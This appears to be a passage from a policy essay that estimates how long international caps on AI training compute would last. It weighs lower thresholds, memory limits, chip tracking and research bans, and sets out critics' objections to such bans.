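Governments can make a limit last longer in several ways. The table shows how many years each would add, calculated with the formula used for the 16-chip cluster. The 2× column uses the most likely rate under a worldwide chip freeze.

| Measure | 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the legal threshold tenfold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Cut the exempt cluster from 16 H100s to one | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
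| Stop an evader from pooling 20 equal clusters | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Keep hidden clusters to 16 H100s instead of 1,000 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Halve the pace of algorithmic progress | 9.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

The last row assumes the same 500-fold gap but halves the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, from 3× to 1.7× a year. Slower progress multiplies the whole duration, so it adds more years when the gap is larger, while limits on hardware add the same number of years whatever the gap.

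#### Lower thresholds and smaller clusters

Lowering the training threshold requires little extra intrusion, because inspectors already monitor the data centres it affects. Each cut stops lawful developers from training models they could previously train, but does nothing about secret projects. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Shrinking the exempt cluster does affect evaders, but it also brings inspectors closer to ordinary people. Five RTX 5090 gaming cards are slightly faster than one H100, so a small office with five of them would exceed a limit of one H100. If the exempt cluster shrank as fast as algorithms improved, it would be down to a single gaming card after about six years if algorithms improved 2× a year, or four years at 3×. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would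 be wrong to try.

#### Memory limits

A cap on the memory of each unmonitored cluster could hinder people who link many small clusters. In the simplest kind of distributed training, each site holds a full copy of the model, so more sites add computing speed but don't allow a bigger model. Barnett thinks such a cap might be enough to deal with distributed training. It would be one of the less intrusive measures, because inspectors could work out a cluster's memory from its chips.

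The draft treaty's memory limit of 1,280 GB is probably too generous to prevent much pooling. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so the limit allows a model with 80 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, which its developers trained over the internet, would have fit within it. The memory limit restricts gaming hardware more tightly than the speed limit does. It allows about 40 RTX 5090s, whereas 76 would match the speed of 16 H100s. With progress of 3× a year, that difference would delay developers by seven months. A stricter memory limit could prevent more pooling, but developers could respond by splitting a model across sites, storing its numbers in fewer bits or training smaller models for longer. A memory limit could therefore gain at most the 2.7 years that the table gives for 20 pooled clusters at the same rate of progress.

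#### A concentrated chip supply

Inspecting chip production would mostly burden a few companies. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally trade chips with one another, but selling chipmaking machines would require American and Chinese consent. Scher and colleagues are stricter about the machines because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips long after its owner leaves the treaty.

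Barnett recommends that, before any treaty, governments steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres and require new chips to prove their location in order to work. Scher and colleagues expect the secure on-chip controls needed for the location requirement to take another two to five years to develop.

Supply controls do little about chips that people already own. The central estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Less than 1% of those, hidden in one place, would be enough for the 1,000-chip cluster in the table. Governments would have to track new chips and also find the existing ones, which Barnett considers harder.

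#### Research bans

The draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training across scattered sites, chip manufacturing, and faster or more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

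If a ban slowed progress from 2× to 1.3× a year, the 16-chip limit would last 24 years instead of nine. No one has tested whether a ban could do that, and there are reasons to doubt it. Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed almost no computation, and two of the most prolific nanoGPT contestants spent at most $4,000 each. A ban on publishing would probably slow people who rely on others' papers, but a state laboratory could continue in secret. AI systems that can do research would make a ban even harder to enforce.

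Past attempts to control ideas have had mixed results. Scher and colleagues cite American arms-export rules that restricted private work on encryption until 1996. The rules may have slowed commercial use of encryption, but the government failed to keep the RSA algorithm from spreading. American courts have never settled whether the government can classify information that private citizens produce on their own. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb could have tested this, but the government dropped it.

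A less intrusive option is to limit the computing power that companies use for research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a rule requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute to serve outside customers. A minimum of 100% would rule out frontier training. The project admits that people would still find ways to run models more efficiently, and that companies might generate training data for later use. The rule also would not restrict developers whom the government can't monitor.

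### The case against such bans

Many critics doubt that a ban could be enforced. A government must convince its rivals that it has no secret project, which is difficult even when it is telling the truth. Barnett points out that a state unwilling to open its military data centres may also refuse access to classified research. He and his coauthors on the draft cite nuclear arms treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections despite deep distrust. Those treaties are good evidence that rivals can agree to inspect large objects such as missiles, but much weaker evidence that they can agree to inspect research that needs only a few people and ordinary computers.

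Others argue that a ban would make AI more dangerous. Matuschak, in *Slow down AI*, lists the objection that algorithms and chips would keep improving during a slowdown, which would help anyone who broke the rules and could cause a sudden jump when the ban ended. This follows from the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year for five years, the first developer to resume training at the old scale would get 32 times as much from the same compute. If it tripled every year, they would get 243 times as much. The objection is strongest against a cap that doesn't restrict research. If research restrictions held progress to 1.3× a year, the gain would be less than fourfold, and governments could also lift the cap in stages.

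Qureshi (2024), in *Compounding Intelligence*, warns against premature and overly restrictive rules that could stifle innovation, and wants policy to follow the evidence. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, and that control becomes far harder once such a model exists. Their reply justifies acting before the danger is proven, but it doesn't show that 10^24 FLOP is the right limit. If models become dangerous only at far higher levels of training compute, the world would give up many useful models for little extra safety.

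The draft acknowledges that governments could abuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, but argues that the alternative is worse because a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. That argument has little force for someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or unlikely. It also doesn't remove the need to inspect ever smaller clusters if a treaty fails to slow research.
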